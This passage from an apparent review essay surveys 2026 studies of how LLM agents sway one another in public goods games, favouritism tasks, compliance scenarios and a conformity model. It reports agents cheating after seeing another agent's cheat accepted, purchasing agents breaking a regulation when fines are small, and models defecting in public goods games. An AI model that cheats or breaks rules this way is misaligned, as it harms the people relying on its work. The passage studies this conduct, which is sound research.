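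Cooperative majorities can also lead a defector to cooperate. Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, found that Qwen Plus never contributed to a public good when it played silently with copies of itself. With four Claude agents, it cooperated 99.5% of the time. The comparison exaggerates the effect of the Claude agents, because the mixed group could talk, and talking alone raised cooperation among Qwen agents to 62%. The study also counted any contribution above zero as cooperation. When groups contained both Qwen and Grok, another frequent defector, and no manager could punish them, both models' contributions fell towards zero.

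Examples of giving can make agents more generous, even without argument. In Chen (2026), *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, agents divided ten points between themselves and two others. Those with no history kept between 3.4 and 8.7 points, depending on the model. After ten rounds in which everyone had to give all their points away, 13 of the 15 OpenAI models kept at most 2.8. Agents also became even-handed after seeing their group treat outsiders equally, and favoured outsiders after seeing their group do so.

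Agents also respond to news of what happened to others. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) had purchasing agents choose between cheap suppliers and certified ones that a regulation covered. When the fine for violations was small, hearing that another company had been fined raised compliance from 8% to 92% for Grok and from 12% to 80% for Gemini. Hearing that another agent had escaped an audit had a smaller effect, lowering compliance significantly in only two of twelve models, but where compliance was already near zero, it had little room to fall.

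### Majorities and memory

A model of conformity helps to explain why either kind of behaviour can take hold. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, repeatedly told agents how many others held each of two opinions and asked which one they supported. If $m$ is the share holding the first opinion minus the share holding the second, an agent chooses the first with probability

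$$P(m)=\tfrac12\{1+\tanh[\beta(m+h)]\},$$

where $\beta$ is the strength of conformity and $h$ is the model's own bias towards the first opinion. This fitted nearly all combinations of nine models and 100 pairs of opinions.

With $\beta=2$ and $h=0.2$, an agent facing an even split picks the first opinion 69% of the time. But if more than about 72% of a large population start with the second opinion, the population settles with about 94% holding that opinion, even though most would have chosen the first from an even split. The formula treats both opinions alike apart from the bias, so conformity can preserve good behaviour as well as bad. However, these agents only stated opinions, whereas an agent that cooperates has to give up some of its own payoff.

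Generous agents' influence on others seems to fade quickly once they are separated. In *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) added one or two agents to groups of ten playing a public goods game. The added agents always contributed everything. One stopped the group's contributions from declining, and with two, contributions rose slightly. The other agents then played once with strangers, keeping only a summary of their beliefs, and those from generous groups gave no more than the rest.

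Cheating faded in a similar way. Vaid gave agents a second problem with an empty record. Within the same conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem cheated on the second, compared with 32% of those that hadn't. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. In Fehr and Gächter's experiments, by contrast, one player's generosity still influenced people four periods later, in groups of new partners. Agents with lasting memory might respond the same way, but these tests didn't include any.
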